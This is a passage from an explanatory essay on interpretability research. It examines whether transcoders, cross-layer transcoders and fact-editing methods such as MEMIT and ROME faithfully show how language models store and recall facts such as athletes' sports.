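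Datapoint features need both a repeated input and a sparsity penalty. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, their product determined whether the feature formed, so frequent repetition can make up for a weak penalty.

Both conditions seem to hold for famous names. "Michael Jordan" appears often in ordinary text, and the early layers produce a similar vector each time. If the model looks him up with hundreds of shared neurons, one dedicated unit is a much sparser description. A transcoder could therefore plausibly form a Michael Jordan feature even if the model had no such unit. This is an inference from a toy model, and the parallel is imperfect, because Olah's layer had stored nothing about p, whereas a language model has certainly stored facts about Jordan. The feature would correctly indicate that the model had memorised something, but it could misrepresent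 how.

To test whether a transcoder's features reflect how the model stores facts, researchers could repeat an invented name, such as Michael Batkin, throughout the transcoder's training text without changing the model. The model has no facts about Batkin to recall. If the transcoder formed a Batkin feature as readily as a Michael Jordan feature, then the Jordan feature would be weak evidence of how the model stores facts.

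### Comparing how the layers respond

The two solutions have different Jacobians at p. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of slopes for how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers of p, the real layer's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The datapoint feature's Jacobian has the same value in all nine entries.

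Olah's remedy is to add a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, ‖J_MLP − J_TC‖². Calculating the full matrices would be very expensive, so Olah instead multiplies each by a random vector v and penalises

‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²,

which is equivalent on average, up to a constant. This "Jacobian matching" removed the datapoint feature, although the three ordinary units remained slightly off.

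Matching the layer's Jacobian is only a partial remedy. A transcoder can improve the match without reproducing the layer's mechanism by adding units with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but strongly affect the Jacobian. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects the layer's Jacobian to have one large component for the active feature and nine small ones for the neurons' other roles, and treats the small ones as noise that a transcoder should ignore. If a model stores facts in shared neurons, however, those small components reflect how it stores them, and a transcoder that left them out would again make the mechanism look simpler than it is.

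Ordinary transcoders for real language models match the MLP's Jacobian poorly. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's, where 1 would mean that they were identical apart from scale. Nearly all of the similarity came from what they call neuron features, whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single neuron. These features alone scored as well as the whole transcoder, while the remaining features scored only about 0.05.

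A score of 0.3 is less bad than it seems, because a transcoder with few active features can't reach 1. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues point out in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed the number of active features. With 64 active features, the transcoder can respond to changes in at most 64 independent directions, out of 2,560 in this model. If the real layer responded equally to all 2,560, no such transcoder could score above √(64/2,560) ≈ 0.16. Real layers respond more to some directions than to others, so the maximum is higher than that, but still below 1. The score also varies with the number of active features. One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders scored 0.276 with 64 active features, and a similar one scored 0.225 with 32.

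The 0.05 is harder to reconcile with the features being real. A real feature could fail to match any single neuron, because the model might compute it with a combination of many neurons. But, as Shabalin and Piotrowski argue, such a feature should still help to reproduce the layer's slopes, and these features hardly do.

They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other. The original layer has 20,480 neurons if positive and negative activations are counted separately, so even these much wider transcoders did not find many more stable features than the layer has neurons. Roughly half of the stable features were neuron features.

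Neuron features are common from the middle of the network onwards but much rarer in the early layers, where models look up names. A feature for a full name is therefore likely to be among those whose connection to the original model is least certain. However, the detailed measurements come from layer 22, which is probably well past the lookup, and cover only tiny changes to the input, so early layers could behave differently.

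Transcoders can be checked more cleanly on a model whose parts are known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested one on such a model. The transcoder reproduced its target with a normalised error of only 0.01, but its output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder's decoder did much worse, at 0.465. Even so, the result shows that a transcoder's parts can differ considerably from the model's own when its output is almost perfect.

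### Skipping a step

Datapoint features can form in a single-layer transcoder. Cross-layer transcoders can misrepresent the model's mechanism in another way, because their features can write to later layers without reading anything computed in between.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is. The first layer has four neurons:

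e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

If a is true and b is false, then e = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If both are true or both are false, e and f are both 0. So e or f is 1 when the first XOR is true, and g or h is 1 when the second is. The single neuron in the second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

This is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. The network therefore takes two steps, and the second depends on the results of the first.

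Lange and colleagues trained transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. The per-layer transcoders reconstructed both layers perfectly and found the right structure, with second-layer features that read only e, f, g and h. The cross-layer transcoder also reconstructed both layers perfectly, but under enough sparsity pressure it never activated a second-layer feature. Instead, it used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false, set the matching intermediate values to zero and cancelled the final answer.

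A graph of the cross-layer features would wrongly show the inputs leading straight to the answer. If we take an input for which the answer is true and erase e, f, g and h before the second layer reads them, the original network outputs 0. The erasure doesn't affect the cross-layer features, because they have already written a 1.

Training favors the table because of the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. This length grows slowly as the feature writes to more layers. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has a length of √4 = 2. Four separate features, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, would have a total length of 4. The tanh in the penalty further reduces the penalty on the longer vector. In CLTs that only cap the number of active features, the extra decoders add no penalty.

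A table of stored facts could have a million rows and still incur little penalty, because the penalty applies only to active features and only one row might be active at a time. This weakens an argument that Lange and colleagues accept, that the shortcut should be discouraged because a shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to do the same job.

### Early layers in real models

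If CLTs skip steps in real language models, they should have more active features in early layers than in later ones. Lange and colleagues trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with about 12 to 15 active features per layer. The first layer of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, the number was similar across layers.

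They also compared existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B on prompts that included memorised text, hand-written examples and ordinary sentences. In the CLT's graphs, nearly all the contribution to the answer came from features in layers 0 and 1, while with per-layer transcoders the contribution built up evenly over the layers.

Both results fit the argument, but neither shows a skipped step. A CLT is meant to merge chains of features that amplify the same signal, such as the Copenhagen chain, and this merging also shifts attribution to early layers. The Gemma comparison used transcoders from two different teams, which could explain some of the difference. Lange and colleagues describe this evidence as indirect because nobody knows the true circuits in these models.

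A larger CLT showed the bias only in part. In Zhuo and colleagues' CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base, the 360 active features per token could fall in any of the 36 layers, an average of 10 per layer. Layer 3 had 13.8, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last layer had 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues link the early surplus to the effect that Lange and colleagues describe, in which extra decoders add little to the sparsity penalty. But layer 16 had the most active features, and across most of the network, layers that were harder to reconstruct had more. Extra decoders don't count toward the cap in this design, so by this account the bias should be at least as strong as in GPT-2. The milder result suggests that how much a CLT collapses depends a lot on the model or the training.

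Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in two open cross-layer transcoders, the more of its output a feature sent to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But the connections could also be faithful, since a feature that correctly sums up the work of several layers wouldn't resemble one neuron either.

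### The MIT licence

The two kinds of transcoder differ most clearly on memorised text. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT licence, a short legal notice found in much published software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with almost complete certainty. Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with both kinds of transcoder.

With per-layer transcoders, they found two important groups of features in the late layers. One promotes every form of the word "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Neither group alone would be enough for such a confident prediction, but "sell" is the word that both promote. The graph also has some direct links from words in the licence to the "sell" features, which may be the memorised part. On this account, the model uses its ordinary grammar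 and adds a memorised correction.

The CLT's graph also has a feature for saying "sell", and one that fires at every comma in this list of verbs. Both connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which either identify particular tokens or fire on almost everything. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb-list features in this graph. If the graph is right, the model recites the licence from memory, without using its general knowledge of grammar.

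Some evidence suggests that the verb-list features are real. The researchers had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features fired where expected in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of those without. Steering against the features changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". The same intervention favoured words such as "publishing" and "printing" in a licence that the researchers made up, which the model can't have memorised. The features therefore influence the original model as their description suggests, even when it is not reciting memorised text.

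A reader objected that the case might show only that this CLT had missed one feature. The researchers replied that the penalty encourages CLTs to miss features from the middle of a computation, and that they were working on more examples. Until there are more, the objection has some force, because any dictionary of limited size will miss some features.

They also concede that the CLT could be right. Gemma might recite the licence using a shallow lookup table, in which case the intermediate steps in the per-layer transcoders would be artifacts. The steering results are evidence against this, but they aren't conclusive. An intervention shows that the model responds to a feature's direction, but the model could respond this way without relying on that direction in normal use.

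In the discussion of the toy network, one of the researchers mentioned an unexplained finding that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, which ought to be the easiest case for them. This is odd if CLTs tend to turn everything into a table, since a model may store memorised text as one.

Readers also questioned whether it matters that a CLT takes different steps if its output is always right. One reader would care only if the CLT made wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying the toy network on values other than 1 and −1. Lange and colleagues liked the test but didn't think passing it would be enough to show that the CLT and the network work the same way. Two programs can both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. The difference matters in practice for factual recall, because someone who wants to change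 a stored fact has to know which weights to alter, and a CLT could predict every answer correctly while pointing to the wrong layers.

The Michael Jordan graph also comes from a CLT, so its short path from the name to basketball may skip steps of a longer lookup. Ameisen and colleagues published a graph from per-layer transcoders for the same prompt, which one could check for any missing steps. Their own explanation of how the model recalls the fact relies on the CLT.

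### Disturbing both models

Ameisen and colleagues also tested their CLTs more broadly. On 20 prompts, they removed every feature in the graph, one at a time, and recorded how later features in the original model changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence that each feature had in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked the effects perfectly from small to large. The graphs rarely missed a large effect or predicted one where there was none.

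This is good evidence that the graphs contain real information about the model. However, some of the agreement comes from the experiment's design, because with attention patterns fixed, it nearly always confirms direct links. The 0.72 figure combines direct and indirect effects, so the graphs may be less accurate about the indirect ones.

Another test compared how a disturbance spreads through each model as a whole. The researchers changed the vector at one token in the original model and made the same change in the replacement model, which they had corrected to match the original on that prompt. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These numbers are consistent, since a cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever the sizes of the changes.

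Agreement got much worse over the following layers. The direction of the change drifted gradually, while its size could be far off, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the replacement model keeps the normalisation factors fixed, while the original model adjusts them as a disturbance grows. Per-layer transcoders did about as well on direction. Their error was smaller after one layer, but it then grew slightly faster with the largest dictionaries.

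These results are more reassuring about single links than about long chains. Looking up a name takes several layers, enough for such errors to accumulate. The interventions in Anthropic's case studies still usually worked, but the researchers changed whole groups of features, checked mainly whether the effects went in the right direction, and usually chose the layer where the effect was largest. The graphs imply much more detailed predictions than these interventions tested. Ideally, as Ameisen and colleagues say, one could predict what changing any feature at any layer would do to any other.

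Testing features individually can also be inconclusive. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) removed single features from open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and most removals had no effect. On average, only about 185 features mattered in Gemma and 255 in Llama, which the paper attributes to redundancy in the CLTs. If removing a Michael Jordan feature changed nothing, that wouldn't prove the feature was an artefact, because other features might carry the same information.

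### Attempts at a more faithful substitute

Lange and colleagues suggest several changes to CLTs. The simplest is to penalise each of a feature's decoder vectors separately, so that writing to four layers would incur about four times the penalty of writing to one. Another is to let features write only to the next few layers, perhaps five, so that training would also take much less compute. They had not tested either change. A reader who had tried something like the separate penalty on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers.

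Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized each transcoder feature at the direction of a real neuron instead of at random. In a dictionary of about 260,000 features, this raised the share of features whose encoder resembled a neuron's from 11% to 92%. It made little difference to how the transcoder's output responds to changes in its input. With 32 active features, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's rose only from 0.225 to 0.238.

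Lindsey, Chen and colleagues propose replacing features altogether. They complain that transcoders "shatter" a computation into very specific pieces. When a transcoder describes addition, for example, it has separate entries for facts such as 6 + 9 ending in 5, while other research suggests that models place numbers in a geometric arrangement where simple transformations do the arithmetic. Their alternative is a sparse mixture of linear transforms:

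f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) UₜVₜx.

As in a transcoder, a vector eₜ and a threshold bₜ determine when each unit of the mixture is active. An active unit multiplies the input by a matrix, UₜVₜ, so what it writes depends on the input, whereas an active transcoder feature adds a fixed vector. In Anthropic's 18-layer model, these mixtures matched the original Jacobians considerably better than transcoders with the same number of active units. The match got worse as transcoders grew but stayed more stable for the mixtures.

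It is unclear how much this would help with facts. A single matrix can store many associations at once, as the constructions with random vectors show, so one transform that is active on athletes' names could in principle store the sports of hundreds of athletes. That might be closer to what the model does, but the matrix would be no easier to interpret than the layer it replaced. Lindsey and colleagues find it harder to interpret what a transform does than to interpret when it is active.

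Researchers can also check a particular path without a better substitute. To tell whether two layers work in sequence or just add to the same feature, Lange and colleagues recommend cutting the link between them in the original model. If the layers only add to the same feature, the behaviour should survive the cut. The Google DeepMind team ran this kind of test when it cut the paths between MLP layers in Pythia 2.8B. The result is weak evidence for a lookup in several steps, so a CLT that linked Pythia's athletes to their sports in one step would probably leave out some of those steps.

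## Changing stored facts and swapping features in trained models

Most of the experiments so far suppressed a group of features and checked whether the right answer became less likely. A more demanding test is to replace the answer with a different one. If each fact has its own path, rewriting one fact in the weights should change only a few features, and swapping one entity's features for another's should produce the other entity's answer. A dense table could also pass both tests, so we also need to check which features change and where they are.

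### Writing a new fact into the weights

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau, Andonian and Belinkov edited weights to test their claim that middle MLP layers recall facts while processing the subject's name. Their method, ROME, changes the output matrix of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer about one subject. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) later introduced MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

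To make a model answer that Michael Jordan plays baseball, MEMIT first searches for a vector δ that makes "baseball" likely when added to the residual stream at "Jordan". It then changes the output matrices of several layers so that together they add roughly δ whenever the name appears. For a single fact, the change to one layer's matrix is

Δ = r kᵀ (C + kkᵀ)⁻¹,

where k lists the activations of the layer's neurons on the name, r is the layer's share of δ, and C records which neurons tend to be active together on ordinary text. On an input with activations k′, the edited layer adds an extra Δk′, which is r multiplied by a measure of how much k′ resembles k.

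A MEMIT edit is much like one of the terms in the matrix memories that Nichani and colleagues analysed, with one part that detects the entity and another that supplies the attribute. The edit is therefore an entity-to-attribute path, and MEMIT can add it whether or not the model already had one.

MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J, which then gave the intended answer for 96.7% of them. The model's accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed, falling from 27.0% to 26.6%. The edited layers can evidently store many more associations.

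### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) finds the transcoder features that belong to a fact by comparing attribution graphs from before and after a MEMIT edit. The prompt was about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the edit changed layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B so that it answered "Rome" instead of "Paris". Both graphs used the same cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which had 426,000 features and was trained to imitate the unedited model.

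They repeated this for 500 facts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs true facts with false replacements. The edits appear to change the graphs greatly, since 94.4% of the features in the edited graphs were new and 27.2% of those in the original graphs had disappeared. If these figures describe a typical edit, the edited graph has about 13 times as many features as the original, because the 72.8% of original features that survived make up only 5.6% of the edited graph.

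Most of the new features probably have little to do with the fact. To filter them out, Friedman and Song looked at prompts about other subjects with the same original answer, such as another landmark in Paris. The edit shouldn't affect these prompts, so they treated any change in a feature's activation there as noise. They kept only the features whose change exceeded the 99th percentile of this noise, which left 14.0% of the gained features and 3.2% of the lost ones.

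The small change of 3.2% is consistent with both a dedicated path and a dense lookup. In either case, features that represent Paris, or promote "Paris" as an answer, should become inactive when the answer changes.

The position of the features is more informative. In the Eiffel Tower case, the lost features were mostly at the last token of the prompt in layers 15 to 25, where the model prepares its answer. One of these lost features responds to text such as "Louvre Museum in Paris", and another to the events of 1789. The new features, which include some for ancient Rome and the papacy, were either in the late layers at that same token or in layers 7 to 10 at the last token of the tower's name. Editing the maker of the Pentium II or the religion associated with the Taj Mahal produced the same layout.

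So the old fact mostly disappeared from the features that produce the answer, not from those at the name, where the lookup should happen. The new features at the name are in layers that MEMIT changed, and may reflect the edit more than how Gemma stores facts. One of them recurred in 12 of 25 edits on unrelated subjects, and Friedman and Song suspect that it tracks the editing itself.

The CLT also can't show the new lookup directly. In layer 3, the first edited layer, the MLP receives the same input as before, so the same features are active. Whatever the edited weights add to that layer's output must go into the error node. The features in layers 7 to 10 respond to what the edited layers below them have written.

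This probably explains much of the damage to the graphs. Error nodes lower the replacement score, which fell by about 0.3 on edited prompts and their paraphrases. It hardly changed on prompts about other subjects. Retraining the CLT on the edited model didn't restore the score, but the retraining lasted only 100 steps.

### Testing the features that changed

Friedman and Song used the unedited model to test whether the changed features affect the answer. For 24 facts, they amplified groups of features that had appeared, to raise the new answer's score, and suppressed groups that had disappeared, to lower the old answer's score. They compared these with groups of the same size chosen only for their influence in the graph. The table shows the change in the answer's score, relative to the average over the vocabulary, for the top 5% of the changed features.

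| Intervention | Features that changed | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer, no noise filter | 9.98 | 5.90 |
| Raise the new answer, with noise filter | 8.16 | 4.94 |
| Lower the old answer, no noise filter | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer, with noise filter | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Comparing the graphs helps find features that can make the model output "Rome". For the old fact, which the model learned in training, the comparison works no better than the ordinary influence ranking, and worse with the noise filter. Single features rarely had much effect in either direction.

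### A louder fact

The old lookup probably survives an edit, because MEMIT searches only for a vector that makes the new answer likely and adds it to what the layer already writes. The vector may cancel the information about basketball, but the method doesn't require it to.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that the old facts mostly survive after editing. They trained a single mask, which is a list of weights in an edited layer to set to zero, on 3,000 edits, then tested it on other edits in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. Setting between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer's weights to zero made the model prefer the old answer to the new one in 68–82% of cases. On a stricter test, the masked model's top prediction matched the original model's in 60–78% of cases.

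The same mask worked for many unrelated facts, so it can't have supplied the old answers itself. The model must still have stored them, either elsewhere in the edited layer or in other layers.

Holmov and colleagues attribute the edit's success to attention. The changed weights write an unusually strong signal at the name, and later layers attend to it too much. In GPT-2 XL, the original answer had an average probability of 4.5% before editing, while the new answer had 87% after editing with ROME. Applying the mask before the edits lowered the success rate from 98% to 38%.

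An edited model sometimes returns to its old answer without any further change to its weights. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) tested edited models on three kinds of adversarial prompt. In Qwen2.5 14B, the original answer came back in 27–62% of cases after ROME edits and in 32–67% after MEMIT edits. The samples seem to be small, since every percentage is consistent with a total of 22, 21 or 15 prompts.

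If an edit mostly overrides a fact, the number of features that change measures how far the effects of the new signal spread, not the size of the fact's original path.

### Where an edit works

ROME edits a layer chosen by causal tracing, a method that adds noise to the tokens of the name until the model loses the answer, then restores the original vectors at one token in a few layers. If most of the answer's probability returns, those vectors carry the fact. On average, restoring vectors had the largest effect in fairly early MLP layers at the last token of the name. Edits there also worked, so the two results seemed to confirm each other.

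Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits to 652 facts in GPT-J succeed best in the layers where tracing finds each fact. They should if an edit works by replacing the stored fact, but they did not. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, the tracing result alone explained 1.6%, and together they explained 94.8%.

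That comparison is less decisive than it seems, because ROME scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation between facts for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, layer choice explained much less of the variation (58.5% on average), and tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

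They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to, so an edit to one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong, because it shows where information about the fact is present rather than where a change would alter the answer.

The problem extends beyond ROME. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* describes a way to find the best possible edit to a model's internal vectors at a chosen location. It gives an example where such an edit seems to confirm that a behaviour is localised at a location where it clearly isn't.

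MEMIT's success in editing Gemma's layers 3 to 10 is therefore little evidence that Gemma normally looks up the Eiffel Tower's city there. The case for an early lookup depends on experiments that remove or simplify parts of the model, such as those by Geva and colleagues and by Google DeepMind.

### Swapping one entity for another

Swapping features doesn't change the weights, so it avoids the problem of adding a new fact to them. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran thousands of swaps in Gemma 2 2B, using a CLT with about 2.5 million features. They automatically grouped the features by how each responded to a few short test sentences about the same entity. To replace Indiana with Minnesota, they suppressed the Indiana groups, amplified the Minnesota groups, and checked whether the model named Saint Paul instead of Indianapolis.

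All their questions take two steps to answer, asking for the capital of the state containing a city, the author of the book in which a character appears, the founder of the company that makes a product, or the first name of a picture's painter. As one control, the researchers swapped random features, matched in number and layer. As another, they swapped the most influential features, with the same total influence as the labelled groups. The table shows how often the model gave the target's answer.

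| Question | Swaps | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups had more chances to succeed because the researchers counted the best of seven combinations of groups for each swap, compared with three random draws. They also searched for a better strength in every condition. With all groups included and one fixed strength, the labelled swaps worked for 31.4% of the capitals and 6.7% of the books. For paintings, the influence control covered only 56 of the 90 swaps, and the difference on those could easily be due to chance.

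Still, the differences for capitals and books are far too large to be explained by the extra attempts. The groups contain information about particular answers that other features lack, even when those features are as numerous or as influential.

Removing an answer was much easier than installing another. For capitals, swaps using random features removed the original answer 83% of the time, compared with 93% for the labelled groups. For the other three questions, random features removed it more often than the labelled ones. A fall in the right answer's score is therefore weak evidence that the suppressed features were part of the path to that answer. However, these swaps also amplified features, which makes them more disruptive than suppression alone.

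Amplifying a few features can be enough to make a model give a chosen answer. People had already labelled groups of features in the Dallas graph, so Birardi and Paulo compared these with automatic groups by trying to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about the other 49 states. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human ones for 38, but each swap required amplifying only about four features with the human groups, compared with 97 with the automatic ones.

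### Features for the entity itself

Swapping only the features that represent the entity rarely worked. The next table groups the features by what they represent, and every swap in it used the same strength. In the books row, the entity is a character such as Holden Caulfield, the intermediate step is the book, and the answer is its author.

| Question | Entity only | Intermediate only | Answer only | Intermediate and answer | All three |
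|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 8.3% | 24.1% | 19.8% | 43.6% | 31.5% |
| Books | 8.9% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% |
| Products | 0.8% | 9.1% | 16.7% | 34.1% | 23.5% |
| Paintings | 3.3% | 1.1% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 3.3% |

Swapping the book features usually changed the author the model named, so the model uses these features to choose its answer. But, like the swap from Texas to California, this doesn't test the first step, which here is from the character to the book. Swapping the answer features tests even less of the lookup, since some of them promote the new answer directly.

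The entity column comes closest to testing that first step. Its low rates are evidence against the simplest version of the readable picture, in which activating an entity feature is enough to recall the entity's attributes. For books, adding the character features to an otherwise successful swap reduced the success rate from 66.7% to 5.6%.

Other explanations are possible. The original name is still in the prompt, so its token embeddings continue to feed the lookup even when the features are changed. Some features in an entity group may detect only a word, not the entity it names. The fixed strength was also often too high, since most successful swaps the search found used roughly a third of it or less.

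Feature labels can also be wrong. Amplifying the features labelled as the company Oculus made the model output "Rift", the company's product, instead of the founder's name.

Features specific to one entity were more common in late layers. The graphs for two states shared 54% of their features in the early layers and 29% in the late ones. Some of the early overlap is inevitable because the prompts differ only in the city. Still, swapping every feature specific to a state changes many features in late layers, where the model has probably finished processing the name.

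A better test of the lookup would change features only at the name and only in the first few layers. For example, researchers could suppress the layer 1 feature for Michael Jordan, activate one for George Brett at the same token, and check whether baseball features in later layers activate. If they did, and features for other baseball players' names had the same effect while random layer 1 features did not, that would be good evidence that the model finds an athlete's sport through such features.

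## Which facts have readable paths

In Birardi and Paulo's tests, swapping labelled features usually produced the intended answer for state capitals but rarely for paintings. Readable paths may therefore exist for some facts and not others. Likely reasons for the difference include how often the entity appears in text, whether the facts follow a rule, how the entity's name splits into tokens, and how many steps the answer takes.

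### How common a name must be

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic measured how common a concept has to be before a sparse autoencoder learns its own feature for it. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then looked for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples from each category.

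In an autoencoder with N features that ever activate, a concept had a 50% chance of getting its own feature when it made up slightly less than 1/N of the training text. The largest autoencoder had about 12 million such features, so that frequency was slightly below one occurrence per 12 million tokens. By this rule, a name that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with roughly a billion such features to have the same chance.

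The model can recall many more facts than these features cover. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Either the dictionary was too small to include the rest, or the model never had separate features for them.

The frequency rule doesn't show whether the features come from the model or the dictionary, because we would expect roughly the same rule if the dictionary were inventing them. Olah's toy transcoder formed a datapoint feature for any input that recurred often enough, although the original layer had no such feature. A frequency cutoff for real names could have the same cause. This is an inference from a toy model, and the Anthropic researchers couldn't tell whether the relevant frequency was in the model's training text or the autoencoder's, because the two were so similar.

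Image dictionaries also leave out rare concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for a feature for birds with purple underparts, which occur in very few of the photographs. None of the four images retrieved with the best-matching feature showed such a bird.

### More entities than features

A large model can easily store facts about more entities than a dictionary has room for. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes an attempt to record GPT-4.1's knowledge by asking it about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about everything mentioned in its answers, and so on for ten rounds. This produced 100 million statements about 6.1 million entities. In samples, about 75% of the statements were correct and 85.3% of the entities were verifiable, which suggests that about 5.2 million of the entities are real. An earlier crawl of a smaller model, described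 in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), found 2.9 million entities.

Anthropic's largest CLT for its 18-layer model has 10 million features in 17 layers, or about 590,000 per layer. One feature for each of 5.2 million entities would fill almost nine of those layers, leaving no features in them for grammar, code or any other topic. The comparison is only illustrative, because the 18-layer model presumably knows far fewer entities than GPT-4.1.

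Frequency is probably the tighter limit. Suppose a model trains on 2 trillion tokens, and an obscure pitcher's name occurs 1,000 times, or once per 2 billion tokens. By the autoencoder rule, a dictionary would need about 2 billion features to have an even chance of including one for the pitcher. With 10 million features, it would have an even chance only for names mentioned around 200,000 times. Nobody seems to have measured this cutoff for transcoders, which might do worse because they divide their features among the layers.

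The transcoder's training text may not include the pitcher's name. Draye and colleagues trained their CLT for Llama 3.2 1B on 307 million tokens. If mentions of the pitcher were scattered at random, the name would have about a one in seven chance of appearing in that text.

In a larger dictionary, some of the extra features go to entities that a smaller one already covered. The smallest of the Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models how training divides a limited number of features between common and rare concepts. If splitting a common concept keeps reducing the error quickly enough, features could accumulate there, leaving almost none for rare concepts. The paper leaves open whether real dictionaries behave this way.

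An entity without its own feature can still be represented by shared ones. A feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Features for celebrities, Chicago and the 1990s could do the same for a famous player. However, shared features don't explain how the model found those attributes. For an obscure pitcher, features for the first name, the surname and athletes in general don't determine the sport, because the crossed names share them.

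The missing information must then come from features that respond to odd mixtures of names, or from the error nodes. In an extreme example of the second case, Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features for refusing. The same could happen with an obscure athlete, but scrambled text is much stranger than a rare name, so this example doesn't show that it does. A direct test would be to sort a few thousand athletes by how often their names occur, then measure how much of the input to the sport features comes from error nodes.

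### Why addition is easier to read

Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because some tables are readable even if each entry rarely comes up. Two-digit addition is the best example. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and plotted each feature's activation on a grid of a against b. Within this task, the plot describes the feature completely.

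The plots showed three main kinds of feature. "Add" features detect one of the numbers, such as one ending in 6. "Lookup table" features detect a combination, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. "Sum" features represent a property of the result, such as ending in 5.

The middle kind exists for the same reason that a neuron can't respond to two basketball players without misfiring. Suppose a feature reads two digits directly and fires for every pair that adds up to 5. It fires on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so by the parallelogram rule it must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which adds up to 5. The model, or at least the transcoder, therefore needs a step between the digits and the sum.

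This table is readable because its entries are reusable. Each of the 100 pairs of final digits applies to 100 of the 10,000 sums. The entry for 6 and 9 applies to 36 + 59, 16 + 89 and 98 others, which form a regular pattern of dots on the grid. The entry for Michael Jordan applies to only one athlete. On a grid of first names and surnames, an ideal feature for him would appear as a single dot, while a unit in a hashed table would appear as scattered dots with no describable pattern.

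Google DeepMind ran about 10,000 such combinations of names through Pythia. The same combinations could show whether each of a transcoder's entity features activates on only one of them, but nobody seems to have tried this.

Interventions in Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly confirmed the addition paths. On 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that the same reasoning predicts, and Ameisen and colleagues advise against giving the exact digits much weight. They also say that some of the less important addition features, which are roughly periodic and harder to interpret, could be artefacts of the periodic way the model represents numbers.

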